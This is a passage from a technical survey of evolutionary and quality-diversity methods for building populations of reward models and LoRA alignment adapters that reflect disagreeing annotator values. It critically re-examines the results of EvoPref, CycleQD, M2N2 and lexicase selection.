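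Ding and colleagues tested QDHF with unreliable answers. Reversing a random 5% of the simulated judgments for the robot arm made little difference, and even with 20% reversed, QDHF outperformed the methods without human feedback. Random errors tend to cancel out over many questions, but people who use a different criterion differ from the majority in the same way every time. Wang and colleagues leave differences between people's underlying preferences to future work.

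Research on images suggests some ways to avoid pooling annotators' judgments. Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, asked people which of three faces was least similar to the other two, and stored each answer with the annotator's identifier and demographic attributes. *Multiview Representation Learning from Crowdsourced Triplet Comparisons* (2023) presents a model for recovering several notions of similarity from such answers. One test uses simulated workers, some of whom compare coloured digits by colour and others by number.

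Another option is to tell the judges what to compare. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), annotators judged images on one named aspect at a time, such as lighting, and could answer "can't tell". Asking which responses express similar values would discourage judges from going by length. It wouldn't remove disagreement about the values themselves, because a religious judge may see a large difference between two replies about grief that a secular judge considers equivalent.

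### Agreement with annotators

The comparisons used to train reward models offer a more direct measure of values, provided they record who chose what. Suppose researchers have sorted the annotators into K clusters with similar choices. An agreement descriptor for a reward model r is the vector

a(r) = (a₁, a₂, …, a_K),

where a_k is the share of cluster k's contested comparisons in which r gives the higher score to the response that the annotator chose. A comparison is contested if the clusters tend to choose differently.

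If one cluster favours direct answers and the other favours cautious ones, a fully direct model has the descriptor (1, 0) and a fully cautious model has (0, 1). Including uncontested comparisons would make the descriptors more similar. If these comparisons made up 80% of the data and both models predicted them correctly, the descriptors would be (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1).

Two models with different values can still share a cell. One might match half of a cluster's choices by agreeing with it about religion, and another by agreeing with it about money. Finer clusters or separate entries for each topic would reduce this problem but make the vector longer.

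The agreement descriptor also limits what can serve as fitness. Accuracy on all contested comparisons is a weighted average of the entries a_k, so models in the same cell would have almost the same fitness, and competition between them would achieve little. Fitness would have to measure something other than the values the descriptor captures. For example, it could measure competence, using accuracy on comparisons where the clusters agree, perhaps because one response contains an obvious mistake.

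The closest existing measurement is in *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), which had seven openly available reward models score the possible answers to questions from US opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups, producing an agreement score between 0 and 1 for each group. Elle also applied this method to PRISM.

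Agreement depended more on the reward model than on the group. On PRISM, agreement with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. The models also tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions, where 1 would mean identical orders. An archive based on these scores might therefore sort models mainly by their overall level of agreement. Subtracting each model's average across groups would remove that overall level and leave the differences between groups.

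Part of the variation between models may come from the conversion to probabilities. Doubling all of a model's scores makes its probabilities more extreme without changing any ranking. The agreement descriptor avoids this problem because it depends only on which response scores higher. It's also unclear whether models produced by a search would rank groups as similarly as these seven do. Elle chose the seven for their high performance on a general benchmark, while the search would produce specialists by design.

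### Too many cells

A grid that divides each entry of the agreement descriptor into ten bins has 100 cells for two clusters and 10²⁰ cells for 20 clusters. A search that evaluated a million reward models per second would take over three million years to try one for each cell of the larger grid. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes this exponential growth as a fundamental limitation of fixed grids.

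Many of the cells could never be filled. If two clusters judged the same comparisons and always chose opposite responses, their entries would add up to 1, so only about ten of the 100 cells would be possible. Real clusters agree more often than that, but nobody knows in advance which combinations are possible.

One remedy is to compress the vector to a few dimensions, as QDHF does with its features. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, finds the directions along which the current solutions vary most. *Loreley* (2026), a system that evolves whole software repositories, uses PCA for its descriptor. In one experiment, 167 programs fell into just 13 of 64 cells.

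For value systems, the drawback is that PCA reflects the variation among existing solutions. If no reward model yet serves a cluster well, that cluster's entry may hardly vary, and PCA will drop it. The search would then have no cell for the first model that did serve the cluster. Retraining the projection later could restore the missing dimension, but only if such a model survived until then.

A second remedy is to fix the number of cells in advance. The researcher spreads, say, 10,000 points called centroids across the descriptor space, and each solution belongs to the nearest one. This limits the memory required, but *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) points out that each cell must cover more of the space as dimensions are added. In two dimensions, a square cell would span 1% of the range on each axis. In 20 dimensions, a cube-shaped cell would span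 63%, so a reward model could go from matching 20% of a cluster's choices to matching 80% without leaving its cell.

*Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the effect on a benchmark designed to crowd solutions together. A leading algorithm filled 81% of 10,000 cells in two dimensions but only 7% in ten. Late in the ten-dimensional search, each batch of 540 new solutions landed in only about 30 cells. The paper's method uses a neural network to estimate how well the search has covered each point, so it can distinguish solutions within the same cell. It filled 89% of the cells in ten dimensions.

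Tjanaka and colleagues also took centroids from a dataset instead of spreading them evenly. In one experiment, the centroids were 10,000 landscape photographs, and the search looked for a face that would suit a hiker in each landscape. For reward models, the centroids could be profiles of real annotators, each recording how often that person's choices match those of each cluster. The number of cells would then depend on the number of people, and no cell would represent a combination of values that none of them holds.

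A search may still fail to reach well-placed centroids. In the hiker experiment, the search filled only 377 of the 10,000 cells. Annotator profiles would also be uncertain for people who made few comparisons, and the profiles would leave out value systems that nobody in the dataset holds.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis propose a third remedy, soft quality-diversity, which uses no cells at all. They treat each solution as a lamp in descriptor space, with a brightness equal to its fitness and light that fades with distance. The value of a point is the brightest light that reaches it from any one solution, and the score of the whole set is the total over all points. Because this total is hard to compute, their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises an approximation:

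Σᵢ fᵢ − Σᵢ<ⱼ √(fᵢfⱼ) exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²).

Here fᵢ is the fitness of solution i and bᵢ its descriptor. The first sum increases with fitness, and the second penalises pairs that are close together. Two reward models with fitness 1 and identical descriptors score 2 − 1 = 1, so the duplicate adds nothing. At a distance of γ they score 1.63, and far apart they score almost 2. The parameter γ replaces bin width as the control on spacing. A larger γ pushes solutions farther apart but usually lowers their quality.

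In tests with 4, 8 and 16 dimensions, two competing algorithms scored slightly higher than SQUAD at 4 dimensions. SQUAD had the highest scores at 16, although its lead in QD-score over the strongest competing algorithm wasn't statistically significant.

SQUAD improves solutions by following gradients, so fitness and descriptor must change smoothly with a solution's parameters. The agreement descriptor doesn't change smoothly, because a model's prediction switches abruptly from one response to the other. Replacing each correct or incorrect prediction with the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's choice would solve this, though the size of a model's scores would then matter again. The result would be a set of reward models trained together by ordinary gradient methods, without mutation or an archive, and penalized for agreeing with the same clusters as one another.

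## EvoPref: evolving a population of alignment adapters

The experiment closest to the proposal evolves policies instead of reward models. In *EvoPref*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) evolved 32 LoRA adapters for one frozen language model, looking for different balances of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They report a "preference coverage" of 82.5%, against 70.0% for ORPO, a method that trains a single model by gradient descent. But this figure measures coverage of topics, not people, and some of the published numbers contradict each other.

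### Scoring the adapters

The frozen model is Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights. An adapter changes some of the model's weight matrices by adding a product BA to each, where B has only 16 columns and A has 16 rows. Each adapter has about 6.8 million numbers to evolve, which start as small random values. The search runs for 50 generations and tests about 1,600 adapters.

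In each generation, every adapter answers the same 256 prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset. Fixed automatic scorers then give it three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Helpfulness:** the average score from a public reward model by the OpenAssistant project, rescaled.
- **Harmlessness:** the share of responses that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labels safe.
- **Honesty:** accuracy on 100 fixed questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

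Human preferences enter the search only through the OpenAssistant reward model, which pools them across annotators, as standard reward models do. The search never compares an adapter with individual annotators' choices.

In the would-be founder example, the direct and cautious answers are probably equally harmless and honest. If the reward model has learned the 70/30 split, it scores the direct answer higher. An adapter that gives cautious answers then looks like a slightly worse version of one that gives direct answers, and you can't tell from its three scores that 30% of people would prefer it.

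### Selection with NSGA-II

EvoPref chooses parents with NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives. One adapter dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The first front contains every adapter that no other adapter dominates. NSGA-II sets those aside, forms the second front from the rest in the same way, and repeats this until it has ranked every adapter. An adapter in an earlier front always ranks above one in a later front.

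Within a front, the algorithm favours adapters without close neighbours. For each objective, it sorts the front and measures the gap between the two neighbours of each adapter, as a share of the front's full range. An adapter's crowding distance is the sum of its gaps across the objectives. Adapters at either end of the front get an infinite distance. The table shows an invented front with two objectives.

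| Adapter | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.75 | infinite |
| B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| E | 0.72 | 0.96 | infinite |

C loses to all the others because B and D offer nearly the same trade-off. A sixth adapter with helpfulness 0.75 and harmlessness 0.80 would lose even to C, because B, C and D all dominate it.

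To pick a parent, EvoPref draws two adapters at random and keeps the winner. This protects the most helpful and the most harmless adapters, however extreme they are, but it doesn't protect values that the three scorers don't measure.

### The archive and crossover

EvoPref keeps an archive alongside the population. The archive is a 10 by 10 by 10 grid whose axes are the three scores. An adapter enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it dominates the adapter already there.

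In MAP-Elites, the axes can be separate from the quality score, so that robots of similar height and weight compete on speed. EvoPref uses the quality scores as its axes, so two adapters in the same cell differ by less than 0.1 on every score, and competition between them achieves little. Under the published pseudocode, a poor adapter can also stay in its cell indefinitely if no better one lands there.

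Chance affects which cell an adapter gets. An adapter whose responses are safe 89% of the time will score at least 90% on about three in ten random batches of 256 prompts, which moves it into the next cell. Guo and colleagues periodically re-evaluated elites to deal with such noise in their experiments with stories and programs, but they describe no such step for EvoPref.

EvoPref creates new adapters by mutation, adding random noise to a parent's weights. With 30% probability, it also mixes in an adapter from the archive. This crossover can bring back trade-offs that the population has lost.

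Averaging two adapters' changes to the model directly could double the rank from 16 to 32. EvoPref avoids this by averaging the factors separately:

A′ = γA₁ + (1 − γ)A₂, B′ = γB₁ + (1 − γ)B₂,

with γ drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.7. The offspring keeps rank 16, but its change to the model is not an average of its parents' changes. With γ = 0.5, it is

B′A′ = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

The last two terms combine one parent's B with the other's A, and neither parent has been tested with them. In the worst case, B₂ = −B₁ and A₂ = −A₁. The parents then change the model identically, but their offspring doesn't change it at all. Parents that share a recent ancestor have similar factors and should combine better.

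### Results on Mistral-7B

Guo and colleagues ran each method 30 times, with 48 GPU-hours per run, and the table shows the medians. RewardBench is a standard test of whether a model ranks the better of two responses higher. Self-BLEU measures how much wording a model's responses share, so lower values mean more varied text.

| Method | Preference coverage | Self-BLEU | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
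| DPO | 67.1% | 0.414 | 74.9% |
| Random search | 68.8% | 0.379 | 71.3% |
| ORPO | 70.0% | 0.389 | 75.0% |
| CMA-ES | 72.5% | 0.361 | 74.0% |
| MOEA/D | 76.9% | 0.342 | 74.5% |
| SMS-EMOA | 78.2% | 0.327 | 74.8% |
| EvoPref | 82.5% | 0.297 | 75.5% |
| EvoPref without crossover | 79.0% | 0.313 | 74.7% |
| EvoPref without the archive | 71.2% | 0.343 | 73.1% |
| EvoPref without crowding distance | 70.0% | 0.352 | 74.0% |
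| EvoPref with 8 adapters | 75.1% | 0.330 | 73.8% |
| EvoPref with 64 adapters | 84.2% | 0.286 | 75.7% |

CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that optimises a weighted sum of the three scores. MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA keep the scores separate, as EvoPref does. MOEA/D gives each member of its population a different weighting of the objectives. SMS-EMOA keeps the members that add most to the range of trade-offs the population covers.

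Removing either the archive or the crowding distance eliminates nearly all of EvoPref's lead over ORPO. But SMS-EMOA, which keeps no archive of this kind, still beats ORPO by 8.2 points, compared with EvoPref's 12.5. High coverage on this measure seems to require some pressure towards diversity, but an archive isn't the only way to supply it.

The results don't isolate the effect of evolution, because the methods learn from different signals. DPO and ORPO learn directly from the choices of HH's annotators, while the evolutionary methods optimise the three automatic scores. A gradient method trained on the same three scores would have made a fairer comparison.

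The same problem affects some of the quality results. Llama Guard classified 91.2% of EvoPref's responses to 500 adversarial prompts as safe, against 89.7% for ORPO, but it had also guided EvoPref's search. On TruthfulQA, EvoPref scored 53.3% and ORPO 51.5%, a difference of about 15 of the 817 questions. The test included the 100 questions used during the search, so the whole gain could have come from them.

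### What preference coverage counts

To measure coverage, Guo and colleagues sorted prompts into 50 clusters and counted those in which accuracy exceeded 60%. They don't define accuracy for a policy, but it presumably means how often an adapter favours the response that annotators chose. They set the threshold at 60% because guessing would rarely exceed it in clusters of that size, which implies about 70 comparisons per cluster.

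A cluster of prompts represents a topic, not a group of people. Suppose annotators split 70/30 on every comparison in a cluster of career questions. An adapter that always sides with the majority is right 70% of the time and covers the cluster, while one that always sides with the minority is right 30% of the time and does not cover it. If every cluster had a similar split, a single majority adapter would reach 100% coverage, and adding a minority adapter would not raise it. A later section examines whether an archive serves people who disagree in this way.

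The random search result suggests that fairly high coverage is easy to reach. Random search, which samples adapters at random and keeps the one with the best weighted score, covered 68.8% of clusters. This was more than DPO covered, even though random search's RewardBench accuracy was 3.6 points lower. Guo and colleagues give no result for Mistral without an adapter, so it isn't clear how much coverage the model had before training.

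The paper also doesn't specify whether EvoPref's 82.5% is for one adapter or the whole archive. Its theory defines coverage for a set of solutions, which suggests the archive. But the DPO and ORPO results are for single models, and a benchmark such as RewardBench normally tests one model at a time.

If the figure describes the whole archive, the comparison favors EvoPref, because an average archive held 187 adapters. Suppose two separately trained DPO models each missed a third of the clusters, and half of the clusters each missed were the same for both. Together they would cover 83%, slightly more than EvoPref. Removing the archive would also cut the number of adapters from 187 to 32, so the effect of removing it would be hard to interpret. If the figure describes one adapter, that adapter agrees with pooled preferences on more topics than competing models do. That would be a useful improvement,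 but it wouldn't show that the adapters differ from one another.

The figures don't quite fit the definition in either case. With 50 clusters, one model's coverage must be a multiple of 2%, so the median of 30 runs must be a whole-number percentage. DPO's median of 67.1% is therefore impossible if each run produced one model and one count. Guo and colleagues may have averaged over several evaluations or sets of clusters, but they don't describe doing so.

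In a further test on 500 real user queries from WildChat, EvoPref covered 79.8% of clusters and ORPO covered 67.1%. WildChat contains chat logs but no human comparisons, so it is even less clear what accuracy means here. If the queries were split evenly among 50 clusters, each would contain ten, and random guessing would exceed 60% accuracy in about one cluster in six.

### The coverage formula

Guo and colleagues support the result with a formula for expected coverage:

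E[Cov] ≥ k(1 − exp(−μT / (gᵐc))).

Here k is the number of "preference modes", each a distinct way of satisfying some of the preferences. The population size is μ, the number of generations is T, and the number of grid cells is gᵐ. The average number of cells per mode is c, which they put at three to five. They state that with μ = 32, T = 50, gᵐ = 1,000 and c = 4, the formula predicts coverage of about 80% of all modes, close to the observed result.

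But these values give an exponent of −1,600/4,000 = −0.4, and 1 − exp(−0.4) is 0.33. The formula gives the predicted 0.80 only without c, since 1 − exp(−1.6) = 0.80.

The position of c is also puzzling. If offspring landed evenly across the grid, they would be four times as likely to hit a mode that spans four cells as a mode that spans one. In that case, c should multiply the exponent instead of dividing it, which would give a coverage of 0.998. Because the printed formula is a lower bound, its value of 0.33 is consistent with the experiment's 82.5% but doesn't predict it.

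The same analysis assumes that one run of gradient descent finds a single mode. With 50 modes, that would be 2% coverage, but DPO covered 67.1% of the 50 clusters, so the clusters in the experiment can't be the modes in the theory. Guo and colleagues describe the analysis as motivation, not a guarantee, so the empirical results don't depend on it.

### The adapters in the archive

Guo and colleagues sort the adapters in the final archives into three regions. Of these adapters, 34% are helpfulness-dominant (helpfulness above 0.82, harmlessness between 0.75 and 0.85), 28% are safety-dominant (harmlessness above 0.90), and 38% are balanced. Across the archive, adapters that score higher on helpfulness tend to score lower on harmlessness (correlation −0.67). Honesty is only weakly related to either.

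The first group is too large for the grid. Helpfulness above 0.82 covers two of the ten intervals on that axis, and harmlessness between 0.75 and 0.85 also covers two. Even with all ten intervals for honesty, that makes 40 cells, each holding one adapter, but 34% of 187 is about 64 adapters. Filling just the 40 cells would require adapters with every level of honesty from below 10% to above 90%, while every median on the full TruthfulQA test was between 50% and 55%. At least one of the published figures must be wrong or refer to a different grid.

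Guo and colleagues also write that gradient methods cluster in a narrow region of trade-offs. Yet they report that 23% of archive members lie in regions no gradient run visited, so gradient runs did visit the regions of the other 77%.

If the broad pattern holds, the archive would still be useful, because a developer could choose a cautious adapter for a medical service and a more forthcoming one for general use without further training. Guo and colleagues read 100 responses and found that some archive members gave concise, direct answers while others gave detailed, cautious ones. Nobody has checked whether this difference in behaviour matches a difference between annotators.

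The paper's publication status is unclear. An early version of SIGEVO's *List of Accepted Papers* for GECCO, a major conference on evolutionary computation, has 151 entries, including EvoPref and the same team's paper on stories and programs. Both also appear in GECCO's *List of Best Paper Nominations*. A later version of the acceptance list, GECCO's *List of Accepted Papers* (2026), has 149 entries and omits both without explanation. Papers can leave a conference programme for reasons unrelated to their results.

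### A different EvoPref in Guo's thesis

A doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), *The Deterministic Horizon*, describes an experiment that has the same name but differs in nearly every detail.

| | Paper | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| Population | 32 adapters | 32 adapters |
| Generations | 50 | 200 |
| Objectives | Helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty | Reward, distance from other adapters |
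| Crossover | Averages the factors A and B | Swaps half of the LoRA blocks |
| Final set | 187 adapters on average | 28 adapters |
| Coverage counts | 50 clusters of prompts | 75 cells of behaviour |
| Coverage | 82.5% | 81.7% |

The two coverage figures are nearly equal, but they measure different things, so neither experiment replicates the other.

In the thesis, the first objective is the average score from an OpenAssistant reward model. The second rewards an adapter for being far from its nearest neighbour in the population. BERT, an older language model, turns each adapter's responses into embeddings, PCA compresses these to three dimensions, and the distance is measured in that space.

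Guo's results include a comparison, missing from the paper, between EvoPref's set and a same-sized set of 28 DPO models trained with different random seeds.

| Method | Coverage of 75 cells | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 34.7% | 0.88 |
| 28 DPO models with different seeds | 54.3% | 0.86 |
| MO-RLHF | 63.8% | 0.85 |
| Group DPO | 68.4% | 0.84 |
| EvoPref | 81.7% | 0.83 |

EvoPref's coverage is 47.0 percentage points higher than that of a single DPO model. Training DPO with 28 seeds instead of one adds 19.6 points, about 42% of that difference, without evolution or any deliberate attempt to make the models differ. Guo calls MO-RLHF, which trains on multiple objectives, the strongest non-evolutionary method and reports that EvoPref leads it by 17.9 points. But Group DPO scores higher than MO-RLHF in the same table, and EvoPref leads it by 13.3 points.

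In the reward column, the average falls with each increase in coverage, although the best single adapter in EvoPref's population scores 0.87, about the same as DPO. The lower average is not necessarily a defect. A pooled reward model would give lower scores to adapters that served minorities well, but also to adapters that were simply worse, and we can't distinguish these cases from the figures.

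The coverage metric must count the cells in which a model's responses fall, because a single DPO model covers 26 of the 75 cells (34.7%), whereas one model would occupy only one cell in a MAP-Elites archive. A chatbot that answers questions about cooking and about grief will spread its responses across a space of text embeddings while expressing a single set of values. Opposite advice may also fall in the same cell, as with other text embeddings.

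The 75 cells also appear to divide the same embedding space that the second objective uses. If so, EvoPref was optimised for something close to the final test, while the DPO models were trained only to predict preferences. EvoPref's lead would then show that a search can spread responses across an embedding space when that is one of its objectives, but not that evolution does this better than gradient descent, because none of the DPO models had that objective.

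It is also unclear how much of the training was done by evolution. The adapters start as random noise according to the text of the thesis, but from a model already trained with DPO according to a figure caption. If the caption is right, gradient descent on human comparisons did the initial alignment, and evolution only spread the adapters out.

Guo also gives a bound on how far EvoPref's coverage falls short of the best achievable:

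c₁√(γ log(1/δ) / n) + c₂/√μ + c₃ exp(−λG).

Here n is the number of preference pairs, μ the population size and G the number of generations. The quantity γ measures how far people's choices depart from the Bradley-Terry model, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Guo reports a predicted shortfall of 0.13 and an observed one of 0.133. But the theorem doesn't fix the constants. With n = 52,000, γ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the first term is only about 0.002c₁, and Guo considers the last term negligible. Nearly all of the prediction therefore comes from setting c₂ to about 0.7. The observed shortfall also implies that the best achievable coverage is 95%, which the experiment didn't measure.

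### Other evolutionary studies from 2026

A stronger test of EvoPref would give a simpler method the same budget, keep all of its results and compare the two archives. *EliteReplay* (2026) made this kind of comparison between MAP-Elites with targeted mutations and plain sampling, giving each 72,000 attempts at 1,000 questions with checkable answers. On questions where both archives held several solutions, two solutions from the MAP-Elites archive used different strategies 66.2% of the time, compared with 45.5% for plain sampling.

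Evolution doesn't always have this advantage. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) used MAP-Elites to find flaws in models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. It searched for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its score. When the set of possible edits was small and fixed, trying every combination worked as well as MAP-Elites on the same budget, both for finding flaws and repairing them.

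Neither study deals with disagreement between people. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) comes somewhat closer, with a formal model in which evolution selects the weights on several objectives. LIMEN, Jaswal and colleagues' system, evolves reward functions but sorts them by the structure of their code. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have evolved learned reward models and sorted them by annotators' values.

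EvoPref's design could support such an experiment if the agreement descriptor, rather than the three scores, defined the cells. Each evaluation should take less compute than in EvoPref, because a reward model can score stored responses, while a policy has to generate new ones of up to 512 tokens. The natural baseline would be a set of reward models of the same size, each trained by gradient descent on one cluster's choices.

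## Whether specialist models survive selection

A cell holds only the fittest model that lands in it, so giving a minority its own cell doesn't guarantee that the model there serves the minority well. If the search measures fitness on pooled comparisons, a compromise model can displace a specialist even in the minority's cell.

### A compromise in the minority's cell

Suppose group A makes up 80% of annotators and group B 20%. One cell is for models that agree with B more than with A, and two models land in it.

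| Model | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | Pooled fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong B specialist | 30% | 90% | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42 |
| Mild B specialist | 55% | 80% | 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 80 = 60 |

The mild specialist takes the cell, which lowers agreement with B's annotators by 10 points. If fitness counts only B's comparisons, the strong specialist keeps the cell by 90 to 80. Separate niches therefore don't protect specialists if the search still measures quality on the pooled comparisons.

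With these group sizes, a model wins if it gains more than a quarter of a point with A for each point it loses with B. The mild specialist gains 2.5 points for each point lost, so it would win even if the groups were equal in size. The strong specialist would survive only if B made up more than 71% of annotators.

Even a perfect specialist can lose. Suppose both groups judge the same comparisons, members of each group always agree with one another, and the two groups choose opposite responses 60% of the time. A model that always chose B's preferred response would agree with A 40% of the time, so its pooled fitness would be 52, still below 60.

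Under the same assumptions, the strong specialist gets 75% of the undisputed comparisons right, while the mild specialist gets 94% right. On the disputed comparisons, the strong specialist always sides with B and the mild specialist does so 71% of the time. The mild specialist therefore gains pooled fitness both by making fewer mistakes and by sometimes siding with A, and the total doesn't separate these two gains.

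A grid that recorded agreement with each group in steps of ten points would put these models in different cells, but such a fine grid becomes impractical with many groups. Measuring fitness on B alone is less precise because it uses less data. With 50 comparisons from B, each model's measured agreement has a standard error of 4 to 6 points, so a model that is 10 points better would sometimes score lower by chance.

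### CycleQD: rotating the quality measure

In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) avoid pooled fitness by giving each of three skills its own archive. The skills are writing Python code, querying databases and operating a computer through its command line. The team first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on each skill, then placed all three resulting experts in every archive.

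In the database archive, fitness is the success rate on database tasks, and the other two skills are the axes, with 15 intervals each. The other archives follow the same pattern. Each generation then has five steps:

1. Move to the next archive in the rotation and pick two parents from it.
2. Merge the parents' weights to make a child.
3. Mutate the child by rescaling the main components of its changes to the base model.
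4. Test the child on all three skills.
5. Offer the child to every archive. It enters if its cell is empty or if it beats the resident on that archive's skill.

If groups of annotators replaced skills, the archive for group B would use agreement with B as fitness and agreement with group A as its axis. In that archive, the mild specialist couldn't displace the strong one, even if both fell in the same cell.

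A model that keeps its cell may still have few offspring. CycleQD selects parents by multiplying each model's standings on all the skills, which favours models that do fairly well on every skill. Suppose an archive holds the strong specialist, the mild one and a majority model that agrees with A 90% of the time and with B 30%. If each factor runs from 0.1 for the worst model to 1 for the best, CycleQD picks the mild specialist as a parent two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-sixth of the time.

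| Model | Coding | Database | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding expert | 70.4 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 37.4 |
| Database expert | 65.8 | 42.4 | 28.5 | 45.6 |
| Operating-system expert | 66.3 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| Experts merged with NSGA-II | 75.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 51.6 |
| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 |

CycleQD's model beats two of the experts at their own skills but scores 4.2 points below the database expert on database tasks. Its average is higher than the 47.7 that using the right expert for each task would give, so these skills evidently help one another. CycleQD's model scores only slightly higher than one merged with NSGA-II, the algorithm EvoPref uses to choose parents.

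Kuroki and colleagues also compared a simpler version of CycleQD, which rotates the skill used as the quality measure, with three separate searches that each kept one skill as the measure. On the same total budget, the separate searches averaged 47.6 and the rotating version averaged 49.4. Each child model can enter all three archives only in the rotating version, so the gain may come more from sharing discoveries than from rotation.

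CycleQD's final archives hold hundreds of models, but all its reported scores come from a single model, a weighted merge of the best model from each archive. The scores therefore measure how good a generalist the search can build and don't show how well the archived models work as a set of specialists.

### Fitness sharing and M2N2

Fitness sharing lowers a model's fitness when other models are similar to it or succeed on the same data. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) describes the explicit version, in which solutions within a set distance of one another divide their fitness. Two identical majority models with a pooled fitness of 78 would get 39 each, less than a lone strong specialist with 42. But this version needs a measure of distance between models. It also starts from pooled fitness, so a lone mild specialist would still outrank a lone strong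 one.

Implicit fitness sharing needs no distance measure. Each data point carries a fixed amount of fitness, which is split among the models that get it right. Forrest, Perelson and Smith studied this kind of problem in a model of the immune system, where the goal was a population of antibodies that work together rather than one best antibody.

Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, apply the idea to neural networks. In their algorithm, M2N2, the fitness of a model θ is

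Σⱼ cⱼ s(xⱼ | θ) / zⱼ,

where s(xⱼ | θ) is the model's score on data point j and zⱼ is the total score of all the models in the archive on that point. The capacity cⱼ is the amount of fitness available, which is 1 when answers are simply right or wrong.

Suppose an archive of 20 models holds the strong specialist, the mild specialist and 18 majority models. Group A supplies 80 of the 100 comparisons and group B supplies 20, and the groups again disagree on 60% of them. Only the two specialists score points on B's 12 disputed comparisons, while the majority models split nearly all the points from A's 48. If mistakes on undisputed comparisons are independent, the strong specialist scores about 9.7 points, the mild one 7.5 and each majority model 4.6. Sharing therefore reverses the ranking by pooled score, in which the strong specialist has 42, the mild one 60 and each majority model 78.

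M2N2 admits a new model only if it outperforms the worst one in the archive, so the strong specialist would be safe as long as its group supplies enough of the comparisons. If every model served one group perfectly and the other not at all, a lone specialist in an archive of 20 would need its group to supply at least 5% of the comparisons. Below that, each of the other 19 models would score higher, and the specialist would be the worst in the archive.

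Abrantes and colleagues tested M2N2 on two specialists built on Llama-2-7B, one for maths and one for web shopping.

| Model | Maths | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

M2N2 produced the best all-round model, but that model lost 34 points in maths. Keeping both original specialists and sending each task to the right one would give an average score of 81.6. M2N2 maintains an archive during the search, but it is meant to produce one merged model.

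The models in the archive also became more varied in which problems they solved early on, then less varied as weak models died out and the survivors combined more skills. MAP-Elites kept weak models, and Abrantes and colleagues consider this wasteful. That is reasonable for maths, where a low score means wrong answers, but with human values, a low score on some people's comparisons may mean that the model represents people who disagree with them.

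### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection avoids totals altogether. To choose one parent, it works as follows:

1. Start with the whole population and put the test cases in random order.
2. Keep only the candidates with the best result on the first case.
3. Repeat with the next case until one candidate remains. If the cases run out first, pick one of the remaining candidates at random.

Selection shuffles the cases again for each new parent. Suppose there are only two cases, agreement with A and agreement with B. The majority model wins whenever A comes first, and the strong specialist wins whenever B does. The mild specialist never wins, although it beat the strong one on pooled fitness.

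Losing every compromise model can also be a drawback. Shahbandegan and Dolson (2024), in *On the robustness of lexicase selection to contradictory objectives*, compare this to choosing a car by quality and price when the only options are the most expensive car and the worst one. Annotators with mixed views might prefer a compromise model to either extreme.

In *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019), Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector proposed that lexicase selection works well because it selects specialists, which they define as programs with low errors on some cases and high errors on others. Their extended study, *On the Importance of Specialists for Lexicase Selection* (2020), evolved populations of 1,000 programs to solve introductory programming exercises. Programs with a worse total error than the median made up 7.9% of the parents under lexicase selection and 3.3% under tournament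 selection, which draws seven programs at random and picks the one with the lowest total error.

To test whether these parents mattered, the researchers removed the programs with the worst totals before selection. On all eight problems, the more programs they removed, the fewer lexicase selection runs succeeded. With tournament selection, the relationship was significant on only two problems. With a newer mutation method, the effect on lexicase selection remained on five of the eight problems, so the value of specialists depends partly on how the search produces offspring.

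In a separate comparison, lexicase selection succeeded in significantly more runs than tournament selection on ten of 11 problems. On one of those ten, lexicase selection succeeded in 61 of 100 runs and tournament selection in 1. Helmuth and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which implicit fitness sharing did better than tournament selection but worse than lexicase selection.

The specialists in these experiments were intermediate steps toward a solution. In one run from an earlier study, 45 solutions appeared in the same generation, all with the same parent, and their grandparent had nearly the worst total error of its generation. But the final product is one program that passes every test, so it "must by definition be a generalist", as Helmuth and colleagues write.

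### What merging does to specialists

Merging two specialists does harm only if the merged model replaces them in the archive, and the amount of harm depends on how compatible they are. Kuroki and colleagues also merged pairs of image models that outline particular kinds of object. Merging the experts on camouflaged objects and polyps kept 95% and 99% of their performance, respectively, while merging the experts on polyps and leaves kept only 40% and 84%. Across the six pairs tested, the average performance kept was higher when the experts' weight changes were more similar (correlation 0.83).

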